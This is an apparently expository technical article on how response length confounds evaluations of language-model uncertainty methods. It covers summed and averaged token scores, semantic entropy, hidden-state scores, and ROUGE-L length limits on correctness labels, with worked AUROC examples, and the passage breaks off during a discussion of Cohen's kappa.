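# Response length as a confound in evaluating language model uncertainty

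## What an uncertainty evaluation measures and where length comes in

Uncertainty quantification for language models assigns each generated answer a number, the *uncertainty score*, which is higher when the answer looks less reliable. Language models often produce fluent but false answers, called hallucinations, and a system that can rank its own answers by reliability can hold back the doubtful ones. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, give the example of passing the corresponding questions to a human operator. Their benchmark covers nearly thirty methods for computing the score.

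Researchers compare uncertainty methods by running them on questions with known answers and checking whether the wrong answers got the high uncertainty scores. Some methods give long answers higher scores simply because of how the score is calculated, and some automatic marking rules tend to mark long answers wrong even when they are right. If both happen in the same evaluation, a method can look good at finding errors partly because it measures length.

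### From one question to one label

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a language model many questions, including which European country has fado as its national music. The dataset pairs the question with a reference answer, "Portugal."

The model generates its answer one token at a time. Tokens are pieces of text, often three or four characters long. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the question and the tokens already written, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Farquhar and colleagues sampled one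 answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and graded it. They sampled ten more at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For example, three tokens with invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make an answer with probability 0.684. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, here 0.38, which can be used as an uncertainty score, the *summed score*. Other methods compare several sampled answers. *Semantic entropy*, proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The entropy is zero if every sample gives Portugal as the answer, and high if the samples are split among Portugal, Spain and Italy.

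None of this uses the reference answer, but the *correctness label* does. An automatic rule compares the generated answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. An *overlap label* is based on the number of words the two texts share, and a *judge label* is the verdict of a second language model given both texts.

The evaluation reduces each question to a pair of values, one score and one label. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions per dataset, so they had 400 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The evaluation then has to summarize each set of 400 pairs as a single number.

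### AUROC by hand, and PRR

The usual figure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but the value has a simpler reading as a probability over pairs, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, take as their starting point. With u for the uncertainty score:

AUROC = P( uᵢ < uⱼ | answer i is correct, answer j is incorrect )

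AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An example with five invented answers is small enough to compute by hand.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Uncertainty score | Truly correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | yes |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 12 | 1.4 | yes |
| D | 4 | 0.9 | no |
| E | 9 | 2.1 | no |

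Three correct and two incorrect answers make six pairs. A and B both score lower than D and E, which puts four pairs in the right order. C scores lower than E but higher than D. That makes five pairs out of six, an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect score would reach 1, and a coin toss would average 0.5. (A tied pair counts as half.)

Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all doesn't change the result. Anything that puts the answers in an order can be evaluated this way, including a token count. The *length-only baseline* uses response length alone as the uncertainty score. In the table, it ranks four of the six pairs correctly (0.67) and misses the other two because C, a correct answer, is longer than both wrong answers.

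Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model. Asking the model whether its own answer is true got 0.698, and entropy computed without accounting for meaning got 0.691. A distortion of 0.01 or 0.02 could swap the last two methods but would leave semantic entropy first, while a distortion of 0.1 could move it out of first place.

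To compute the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), one rejects answers starting with the most uncertain and plots the average quality of those that remain against the fraction rejected. The PRR is the area under this curve, rescaled so that rejecting at random gives 0 and rejecting the worst answers first gives 1.

PRR accepts graded quality scores as well as right-or-wrong marks, so it needs no cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Vashurin and colleagues prefer it for that reason, because they find the choice of cut-off in earlier work "quite arbitrary" and results with different cut-offs hard to compare. Versions of PRR also differ. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of all answers is seldom practical.

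### The label is a stand-in

The calculation above uses the last column of the table, which researchers rarely have in practice, because a human would have to check whether each free-form answer from each model is right. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the evaluation protocols of fourteen works on uncertainty in text generation. Two used human judgements, and the other twelve relied on word overlap, learned similarity or a judge model. A published AUROC is therefore nearly always computed against a proxy for correctness, and PRR has the same problem because its quality scores usually come from the same kinds of proxy.

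One wrong label in the table can change AUROC substantially. Suppose the rule wrongly marks answer C as incorrect. A and B are then labelled correct and C, D and E incorrect, and all six pairs are in the right order. AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1.00, although the method is the same and the labels are less accurate. If the rule had mislabelled A instead, AUROC would have dropped to 0.50.

The effect of label errors therefore depends on which answers the rule gets wrong. Errors unrelated to the scores pull AUROC toward 0.5, which makes methods harder to tell apart but does not, on average, favour any of them. Errors correlated with the scores favour some methods over others. Answer C, whose mislabelling raised the score's AUROC so much, is the longest in the table. The same error raises the length-only baseline's AUROC even more, from 0.67 to 1.00.

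### What length can do to an evaluation

In the fado example, the graded answer was "Portugal." When Farquhar and colleagues sampled further answers from the same model, it produced "'Fado' is the national music of Portugal." The first answer has one word and the second has seven, but both are correct for the same reason. The wording of the prompt can also change answer length, on a larger scale. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" in their main experiments and for answers as concise as possible in a further set.

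The summed score will usually rate the sentence as the less reliable of the two, because every token has a probability below one and so adds something to the sum, however predictable it is. The name may add less once the rest of the sentence has led up to it, but the other six words still add to the total. This is a mechanical effect of length, and it would occur even if the model could reliably answer the question.

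An overlap rule also treats the two answers differently, so here length affects the label, again without changing what the answer claims. Only one of the sentence's seven words appears in the reference. Its F1 score, which balances the share of the answer found in the reference against the share of the reference found in the answer, is 0.25, compared with 1 for the bare name. With a common cut-off of 0.5, the sentence counts as wrong.

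But long answers can also be wrong more often even when the score and the label are both sound. A hard problem may lead the model to write a longer answer and also to get it wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 for output length alone on open-ended competition mathematics, against 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The paper argues that the mathematics figures reflect a real signal, because length there tracks difficulty across a wide range, and that length-dependent labelling cannot account for them.

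Length gives a method a spurious advantage or disadvantage only when it affects both the uncertainty score and the errors in the correctness labels, which is called *shared length bias*. For example, a long correct answer may get a high uncertainty score and be wrongly labelled "incorrect", so the evaluation counts it as a detected error. If a method's score instead falls as answers get longer, the same bias can work against it. When the score depends on length but careful people label the answers, the AUROC is valid. A method that gives long correct answers high uncertainty then ranks some pairs wrongly, and its lower AUROC reflects a real weakness. When the labels depend on length but none of the scores do, the mislabelled answers are scattered through every ranking and pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5.

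A real link between length and error does not settle whether an uncertainty method is good, though. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone reaches an AUROC of 68.6%, nearly the same as the 68.8% of Feature-Gaps, a supervised method. When the evaluation controls for length, the AUROC of length alone falls to 52.4%. Even if every label is correct, a method that only matches a token count, which takes almost no computation, may add little to it.

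### Where the debate began

The issue arose from conflicting published results. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library and benchmark by Ekaterina Fadeeva and colleagues, measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, and with an embedding-based score. For one of its two seven-billion-parameter models, on the conversational question set CoQA, the probability of the whole answer, which ranks answers exactly as the summed score does, reached a PRR of 0.35 under ROUGE-L. Semantic entropy, which needs many samples, reached 0.32, and perplexity, which averages over tokens instead of summing, reached only 0.11. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues used judge labels and found that semantic entropy performed much better than the alternatives. The two studies used different models, datasets and summary metrics, so the conflict could have had several causes.

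In *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI, Santilli, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran one evaluation with an overlap label and one with a judge label. They found that the earlier works had reached conflicting conclusions because the scores and labels interacted through response length. Scores sensitive to length, such as sequence probability, had looked better than they were. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who identify the two earlier works as those of Fadeeva and Farquhar, were making a related criticism at the time, that researchers can make a method look better by choosing a correctness rule that favors it. In their test, answer length used as an uncertainty score ranked in the top three on 31% of the question-answering datasets under an average of several judges, and on 56% under the rule that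 favored it most.

A fuller version by Santilli and colleagues appeared in July 2025 as a short paper at the ACL conference in Vienna. It covers seven labelling rules, four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods, and adds a formal argument that any factor affecting both the uncertainty score and the label errors, not just length, will bias AUROC. The group also had four annotators grade each of 450 answers to see which automatic labels are reliable. Token and character counts were competitive with the uncertainty methods under labels based on word overlap and embeddings, but ranked last under judge labels.

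## How answer length enters uncertainty scores

Researchers compute uncertainty scores from token probabilities, differences among several sampled answers, or the model's internal activations. Answer length can affect all three kinds of score. Many scores rise as answers get longer, and others fall. In one study, perplexity rose with length on one model and fell on another.

### Scores that add over tokens

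Let pₜ be the probability that the model gave to token t of its answer, and L the number of tokens. The summed score is

S = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_L

The summed score adds up the negative log probability of each token in an answer. None of these terms is negative, so an extra token can't lower the score. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and a score of 0.53 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). An answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and a score of 2.11 nats, which is four times as high even though the individual tokens are equally probable in both answers.

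Santilli and colleagues skip the logarithm and use the negative probability of the whole answer, which gives the same ranking. Papers often call either version maximum sequence probability (MSP), but *U-Space* uses "MSP" for a score based only on the first token's probability.

The summed score also equals L times the average term, so it depends on the token probabilities as well as the length. A 20-token answer with every token at 0.99 scores 0.20, less than the 0.53 of the 5-token answer above. The effect of length on the ranking depends on how much each factor varies across a dataset. Length determines most comparisons if answers run from 3 to 60 tokens and the average term differs by a factor of two at most, but it determines few if nearly all answers have about ten tokens.

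TokUR and SentenceSAR, two more elaborate scores in *U-Space*, also sum over tokens. TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights, runs the same answer through the model five times, and sums how much the predictions change across tokens. SentenceSAR starts from the summed scores of ten sampled answers and adjusts each one according to how similar the other samples are to it.

### Scores that average over tokens

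Dividing the summed score by L gives the mean negative log-probability, and the exponential of that is perplexity:

A = S / L

perplexity = exp(A)

Both rank answers the same way. Ielanskyi and colleagues credit Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales with popularizing this kind of length normalization as a way to compare the entropy of sequences of different lengths.

Mean token entropy averages, across positions, the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible next tokens. At position t this entropy is Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), which is high when several tokens are plausible. As *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) points out, perplexity depends on the tokens the model picked, while mean token entropy uses the full distribution at every step.

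If every token has a probability of 0.9, averaging completely removes the effect of length, so A is 0.105 whether the answer has 5 tokens or 20. In real answers, the probabilities vary from token to token. In "'Fado' is the national music of Portugal", most of the uncertainty is probably about the country, since nearly everything else comes from the question. Suppose one token in an answer has a probability of 0.3 and all the others have 0.99.

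| Score | 2-token answer | 12-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity | 1.83 | 1.12 |

Both answers contain the same uncertain token, and their summed scores are almost equal. The average is more than four fifths lower for the 12-token answer, because its ten extra tokens add almost nothing to the total but still count in the divisor. By the average, the 12-token answer appears less uncertain than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.85, which scores 0.16.

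Adding confident tokens lowers mean token entropy in the same way. If the model splits its probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 among three tokens at the doubtful position, and 0.99 and 0.01 between two tokens at every other position, the mean entropy is 0.57 for a 2-token answer and 0.14 for a 12-token answer.

The TokenSAR method also averages over tokens, but with unequal weights. As Ielanskyi and colleagues describe it, a token gets more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the text more. If the doubtful token had 0.8 of the weight in both answers, each would score about 0.97, and filler words would affect the score much less.

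Average uncertainty per token can also fall in longer responses because later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) sorts the tokens of many responses into 20 bins by position and finds that the average log-probability rises steadily from the first bin to the last. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more confident as the text it is continuing grows. But only long responses have tokens in the late bins, so part of the rise could come from long responses being more predictable from start to finish, rather than from a change within each response.

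*U-Space* includes two more averages. Self-Certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, and DeepConf averages the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

Other scores use one position instead of an average. Maximum token entropy is the highest Hₜ in the answer. Adding tokens can't lower it, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a high value. A first-token score has no such mechanical link to length. Neither does P(True), which is the probability of a single reply token when the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true.

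### A padding experiment

*U-Space* also directly tested the effects of summing and averaging, using 24 short factual questions such as what color snow is. The researchers first had the model Gemma 4 answer each question with an empty reasoning block. They then kept the same answer and inserted a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) into the reasoning block before it, using 100 different lengths, including 20,000 tokens. They checked that greedy decoding still produced the same answer at every length. Since the question and answer stayed fixed, any systematic change in a score came from the inserted tokens.

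The summed score and TokUR rose because every number in the sequence added a positive term. The mean negative log-probability, mean token entropy, Self-Certainty and DeepConf all drifted toward their values for the counting sequence alone, which is highly predictable. The first-token score stayed nearly constant. A score read from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning changed modestly at first, then also stayed nearly constant.

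The experiment isolates the arithmetic, but it uses an extreme kind of filler. Ordinary answers get longer because the model adds claims or explanations, and if the new tokens are less certain than the average so far, they raise the average uncertainty.

### Scores from several samples

Monte Carlo sequence entropy, the simplest entropy method, sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each sampled answer and averages these sums over the samples, so it rises with answer length. The normalized version divides each sum by the number of tokens before averaging over the samples, so a few uncertain tokens affect the score less in a longer answer.

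The naive entropy formula in Santilli and colleagues sums −P log P over the samples, where P is the probability of a whole sample. This term is small when P is near one, largest when P is 0.37, and small again near zero. If every token has probability 0.9, a 5-token sample contributes 0.31, a 20-token sample 0.26 and a 50-token sample 0.03. Taken literally, the formula gives very long answers low uncertainty, the opposite of what the summed score does. An implementation that first rescales the sample probabilities to sum to one would avoid this.

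For semantic entropy, the formula is

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the total probability of the samples in meaning group i. The version in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) divides the group probabilities by their total, which cancels any effect of length that all the samples share. Take two samples with different meanings and every token at 0.9. If both have 20 tokens, each group gets half the probability and the entropy is 0.69. If one has 5 tokens and the other 20, the shorter one gets 83% of the probability and the entropy drops to 0.46, although the tokens are no more certain than before.

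Length-normalized semantic entropy replaces each sample's probability with exp(−A), which is 0.9 for both samples here, so the entropy returns to 0.69. The creativity paper justifies this step because long sequences otherwise contribute too much to the entropy. That is true of the Monte Carlo average, where a long sample adds a large term, but once the group probabilities sum to one, a long sample has too little weight. The semantic entropy in *U-Space* uses normalized probabilities and scores only the final answer in each sample, without the reasoning before it.

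Length can also change how answers are grouped, and normalizing probabilities doesn't correct this. A language-inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose one sample answers "Portugal" and another adds that the music comes from Lisbon. The longer answer implies the shorter one but not the other way round, so a strict test separates them.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when models handle images as well as text, their short answers were often identical even at temperature 1, so all the samples fell into one group and the entropy was close to zero. Answers with more varied wording formed more groups. Some of that variation may reflect real uncertainty, since a long answer makes more claims and the model can be wrong about any of them.

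### Hidden states and trained probes

At each token position the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. Effective rank measures how many directions these states spread over. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) adapts it as a hallucination score by stacking the hidden states into a matrix Z, taking the eigenvalues λₖ of ZᵀZ, and computing

eRank = exp( −Σ qₖ log qₖ ), with qₖ = λₖ / Σ λⱼ

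The effective rank is 1 if all the states point the same way and 10 if they spread evenly over ten directions. A matrix with L rows has at most L nonzero eigenvalues. This matrix has one row per answer token, so the maximum score is 3 for a 3-token answer and 30 for a 30-token answer.

The paper's rationale is that a low effective rank may point to hallucination, because the model is relying on less of its context. Length works against this signal because long answers tend to have higher effective ranks, and hallucinated answers in the same study tended to be longer.

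Two related scores also use eigenvalues. LogDet takes the log-determinant of the covariance matrix for a single answer, and Eigenscore measures how consistent the hidden states of several sampled answers are. Longer samples can differ in more ways, which could raise Eigenscore, but the paper measures only the link between Eigenscore and length, not its cause.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is correct. Santilli and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last answer token, some with judge labels and some with overlap labels. The probe is trained to match its labels, including the wrong ones. If a labelling rule marks long correct answers as wrong, and the hidden state contains information about length, the probe can reduce its training error by predicting "wrong" for long answers. Its score then depends on length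 even though it isn't calculated by adding or averaging over tokens.

It is hard to tell from their probes how strong this effect is in practice. Their overlap labels use ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, which extra words can't lower. An F1 label, which penalizes extra words, would give a probe more length bias to learn.

A method can also use labels to a lesser extent. The Feature-Gaps method in *U-Space* compares hidden states after an honest and a dishonest instruction. It uses labelled answers to choose which layer to read and which direction counts as uncertain.

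### Slopes in translation, summarization and mathematics

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how six scores change with length. They tested three models of eight or nine billion parameters on eight translation datasets, and two of those models also on news summaries (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). From each dataset they took 2,000 random examples. They averaged each score over answers of similar length, normalized the scores and the lengths, and fitted a straight line by least squares. For Llama 3.1 8B the slopes were:

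| Score | Czech–English translation (WMT14) | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | +0.467 | +0.142 | +0.418 |
| Mean negative log-probability | −0.070 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.083 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Monte Carlo entropy | +0.449 | +0.042 | +0.273 |
| Normalized Monte Carlo entropy | −0.004 | −0.026 | +0.096 |
| Lexical dissimilarity of samples | +0.046 | +0.029 | +0.219 |

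(The paper calls the second row perplexity, but its formula leaves out the exponential. Lexical dissimilarity is one minus the average ROUGE-L between pairs of samples.)

The normalization makes the slopes comparable between scores, but 0.467 isn't a change per token. It also isn't a correlation, because a line through averages doesn't show how widely individual answers scatter around it.

The signs of the scores' slopes against length are consistent with the formulas. In all 24 combinations of model and translation dataset, the summed score has a positive slope, between 0.203 and 0.631, while mean negative log-probability and mean token entropy have negative slopes. On Czech–English, the summed score's slope is more than six times as steep as that of mean negative log-probability. On XSum, the two means have steeper slopes than the summed score. The summed score is length times mean negative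 log-probability, so when that mean falls in longer summaries, it partly offsets the effect of the added length.

Normalized Monte Carlo entropy is flat across answer lengths on Czech–English (p = 0.76 for the slope), possibly because it averages over samples whose lengths differ from that of the answer whose length is plotted. On the WMT14 Russian–English data, however, its slope is −0.088 for Llama and −0.171 for EuroLLM 9B, and on GSM8K it is positive. Lexical dissimilarity doesn't use token probabilities, yet it rises clearly with length on GSM8K, so comparing samples doesn't by itself remove the effect of length.

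A slope can't show whether the influence of length is misleading, because longer answers may really be worse. But on Czech–English, COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, had a slope of only −0.032, far too small to account for the rise in the summed score.

### Perplexity changes sign between models

*The Illusion of Progress* reports Pearson correlations between scores and answer length in question answering. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The study used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on the question sets NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with prompts asking for answers "as briefly as possible".

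| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| Effective rank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |

In a linear fit, answer length accounts for 68% of the variance in Eigenscore on Llama and 80% on Mistral, based on squared correlations. For semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, the figures are 19% and 40%. Its correlation with length is therefore moderate, and much weaker than Eigenscore's.

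Perplexity and length-normalized entropy, the latter computed here from several samples, go up with length on Llama and down on Mistral. LogDet goes down with length on Llama and up on Mistral. The paper doesn't explain why the direction depends on the model.

Dilution would explain the negative values on Mistral but not the positive ones on Llama, where the tokens of long answers must have been less certain on average. Llama may answer easy questions in a word or two and write more when the question is hard. Refusals may also contribute, because a refusal is usually longer than an answer that only gives a name. When the prompt included example questions, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and Mistral refused 117.

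The correlation could also come partly from how it was calculated. Taking the exponential stretches large values, so a few long answers with extreme perplexities could raise a Pearson correlation a lot. The study also used prompts with and without example answers. If the correlations pool the two, a general difference between the two sets of answers would look like an effect of length.

The slope's sign also doesn't seem to be a fixed property of Llama. Vashurin and colleagues found a negative slope for Llama 3.1 8B on every dataset they tried, but they used different tasks and the base model, which has no instruction tuning.

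Comparing several answers to the same question would help, because it holds the question's difficulty fixed. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) defines a measure of this kind, the correlation between length and entropy per token among answers to a single prompt. If this correlation were negative for Llama while the correlation across questions stayed positive, differences between questions would be the more likely cause. The sign change is still unexplained, so the direction of perplexity's length bias needs to be measured on each new model or task.

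Santilli and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between uncertainty scores and answer length, in both tokens and characters, for single-sentence answers from models of about seven billion parameters. Like AUROC, Spearman correlation depends only on ranks, so extreme values have less influence on it and taking the exponential of a score doesn't change it. Several scores correlated significantly with length, some positively and some negatively.

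### Correlation with length after accounting for errors

An uncertainty score can correlate with answer length even if length doesn't affect the score. If wrong answers are longer, and the score is correctly higher for wrong answers, it will also be higher for longer answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tries to separate the effect of length from that of correctness by calculating the correlation between score and length twice, the second time after removing the linear effect of the correctness label from both.

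The paper's score is a confidence computed from the first answer token, so a negative correlation with length means that longer answers get lower confidence. The raw correlations lie between −0.11 and −0.25. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the raw correlation is −0.16 for Llama and −0.13 for Mistral, and the adjustment nearly removes it, leaving −0.02 and −0.03. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remains for both models, which the paper lists as a limitation.

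Summing and dilution can't explain that remainder, because the score uses only one token. Hard questions may make the first token less certain and the answer longer, even when the answer is right. The adjustment also depends on the labels. If the labelling rule tends to mark long correct answers as wrong, controlling for the label removes part of the length effect along with the effect of error.

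*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between answer length and how well the scores it tests detect hallucinations. It compared detection across length ranges on one dataset, the only one in the study with widely varying answer lengths. An attention-based score's detection performance improved from 0.50 to 0.77 across the length groups on one model but showed no trend on another. These findings are compatible with the strong correlations above, because a score can rise steeply with length overall and still separate right from wrong answers equally well among short answers and among long ones.

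## How answer length enters correctness labels

Overlap labels are usually based on ROUGE-L. Its formula includes answer length, so we can calculate how long a correct answer can be before it is labeled wrong. Embedding measures and judge models have no such formula, so their dependence on length has to be measured.

### ROUGE-L and its length limit

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced the measure for grading summaries. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. With m words in the reference and L in the answer (words here, not tokens, because ROUGE counts words):

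recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / L

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 · LCS / (L + m)

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer that appears in the reference. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in the same order and scores 3/4. The candidate "the gunman kill police" scores 2/4.

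Lin's full formula includes a weight for recall relative to precision, and F1 weights the two equally. The Document Understanding Conference, which ran the summarization contests, set the weight so high that only recall mattered. That was fairly safe because the contests asked for summaries of about 10, 50 or 100 words, so nobody could gain much by writing more. Uncertainty researchers mostly use F1, on answers whose length the model chooses.

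Suppose an answer contains the whole reference in the right order. Then LCS = m and

F1 = 2m / (L + m)

which reaches a cut-off t only if

L ≤ m (2/t − 1)

The limit is 3*m* words at a cut-off of 0.5, about 5.7*m* at 0.3, and 19*m* at 0.1. A correct answer longer than the limit counts as wrong, regardless of the extra words' content.

The prompt in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) includes an example question asking which Oscar-nominated film had *You Sexy Thing* as its theme song. The reference answer has three words, so the limits are 57, 17 and 9 words.

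| Answer | Words | F1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Full Monty | 3 | 1.00 | right | right | right |
| You Sexy Thing was the main theme song for The Full Monty | 12 | 0.40 | right | right | wrong |
| The same sentence, plus "a British comedy released in the year 1997" | 20 | 0.26 | right | wrong | wrong |

When the reference is one word, an answer can have at most five words to be marked correct at an F1 threshold of 0.3, and three at 0.5, which rules out nearly any complete sentence. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and answers in a twelve-word sentence that gives the author and the date. The reference is "1813", so F1 is 0.15. According to the paper, penalties of this kind are the most frequent ROUGE error.

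Short wrong answers can score too high. An answer that shares k words with the reference, in order, scores 2k/(L + m). "The Commitments" is a wrong answer to the film question, but it shares the word "the" and is only two words long, so it scores 0.40 and passes the 0.3 threshold, while the correct 20-word answer fails. In another example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the model answered 23 episodes for a season that had 24. One of the two words matches, so the answer scores 0.5.

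Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 rescues the long correct answers, but a three-word reference then accepts any wrong answer of up to 17 words that happens to contain one of the three. (Some of ROUGE's errors have nothing to do with length. "Elevation" scores zero against the reference "relief", although either word answers a question about what topographic maps show.)

### Cut-offs in published work

Santilli and colleagues collected the cut-offs that earlier evaluations used. For ROUGE-L F1, they list 0.5 for Jinhao Duan and colleagues (2024) and Chao Chen and colleagues (2024), while Lukas Aichberger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. At 1.0, only a word-for-word match counts as correct. *Semantic Density* (2024), by Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen, covers the same range but uses 0.3 for its main results, as does *The Illusion of Progress*. The list also gives 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues,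 but their paper requires a score above 0.3 and uses 0.5 only as a check.

The values listed for the other measures are 0.3 for SQuAD F1 (Farquhar and colleagues), 0.9 for SentenceBERT similarity (Chen), and 0.5 for AlignScore (the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues).

Kuhn and colleagues report that raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the share of answers counted as right from 82.4% to 76.6% on CoQA and from 50.6% to 45.6% on TriviaQA. A stricter cut-off can only change a label from right to wrong, so 5% to 6% of the answers were relabelled. Requiring an exact match lowered the shares to 64.6% on CoQA and 39.4% on TriviaQA.

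Those answers were short. They came from OPT base models, and the TriviaQA prompt showed ten questions answered with only a name. Instruction-tuned models tend to write sentences, so far more of their correct answers can exceed the limit.

### Recall ignores length but rewards lists

ROUGE-L recall is LCS/m, which doesn't depend on the answer length L. An answer that contains the whole reference scores 1 at any length, so all three answers in the table above pass.

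Santilli and colleagues used recall with a cut-off of 1.0 as one of their labels, and they point out that a model can get credit for listing several candidate answers if one of them is right. Against the reference "Portugal", the answer "Portugal, Spain or Italy" has a recall of 1, and so does "It was not Portugal". Extra words sometimes raise recall, so any length bias that remains favours long answers.

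F1 doesn't reliably rule out lists of candidate answers either. At a threshold of 0.3, the four-word answer "Portugal, Spain or Italy" passes with an F1 of 0.4, while the correct seven-word sentence about fado fails with an F1 of 0.25.

A recall cut-off below 1.0 can also cause long wrong answers to be labelled correct. If an answer needs to contain only half the words in the reference, "the" is enough to match "The Who", and longer answers are more likely to contain "the". Santilli and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 to label training data for one of their probes, but not to grade the uncertainty methods.

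### Word bags, embeddings and judges

SQuAD F1, named after the reading-comprehension dataset, compares the answer and the reference as bags of words and keeps the best score if there are several references. Ignoring word order makes it somewhat more lenient than ROUGE-L, but an answer that contains the whole reference still scores 2m/(L + m), so length limits the score in the same way. This is also true of ROUGE-1 F1, which counts single words.

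BERTScore compares tokens through embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them, so a synonym can earn partial credit. Precision is the average similarity between each token of the answer and the most similar token of the reference. Matching in the other direction gives recall. Extra words still lower an answer's score, but less than in ROUGE, because few of them score zero. If the three words of a name match perfectly and every other word in the answer has a similarity of 0.6 (an invented figure), F1 is 0.824 for a 12-word answer and 0.795 for a 20-word answer. Santilli and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.8, the value that agreed best with human graders, so the 20-word answer would narrowly miss it.

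SentenceBERT similarity represents each text as a single vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. A sentence containing a name, a date and a genre has a different vector from the name alone, so length can affect the score even though it isn't part of the calculation. Santilli and colleagues tried similarity cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.9 and found that agreement with people depended heavily on the choice.

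Comparing embeddings doesn't necessarily identify correct answers better than measuring word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* tested how well several measures separate the answers that a judge model called right from those it called wrong. With no example answers in the prompt, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, reached an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, reached 0.77 and 0.73. ROUGE-L scores clearly contain information about correctness, but AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, and much of the error in ROUGE-L labels comes from applying one cut-off to answers of very different lengths.

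AlignScore is a smaller language model, RoBERTa, trained to assess whether one text is consistent with another. Its training data came from tasks such as natural language inference, paraphrase detection and fact verification. Santilli and colleagues group it with the judges, although it returns a continuous score that needs a cut-off.

Santilli and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, as their prompted judge, with the prompt of Farquhar and colleagues. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o mini with a prompt that contains graded examples. One example is an answer, marked correct, that names the actor Robert Downey Jr. and also mentions his role and the film series. That answer has 17 words if words joined by a slash are counted separately. Its ROUGE-L F1 is therefore exactly 0.3, and a rule that requires more than 0.3 would reject it.

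### Comparing labels with human grading

Kuhn and colleagues graded 200 answers per dataset by hand and found that ROUGE-L above 0.3 gave the same verdict for 89% on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. The CoQA figure is less impressive than it looks, because the rule marks 82% of CoQA answers right and a label that did so at random would often agree with people too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

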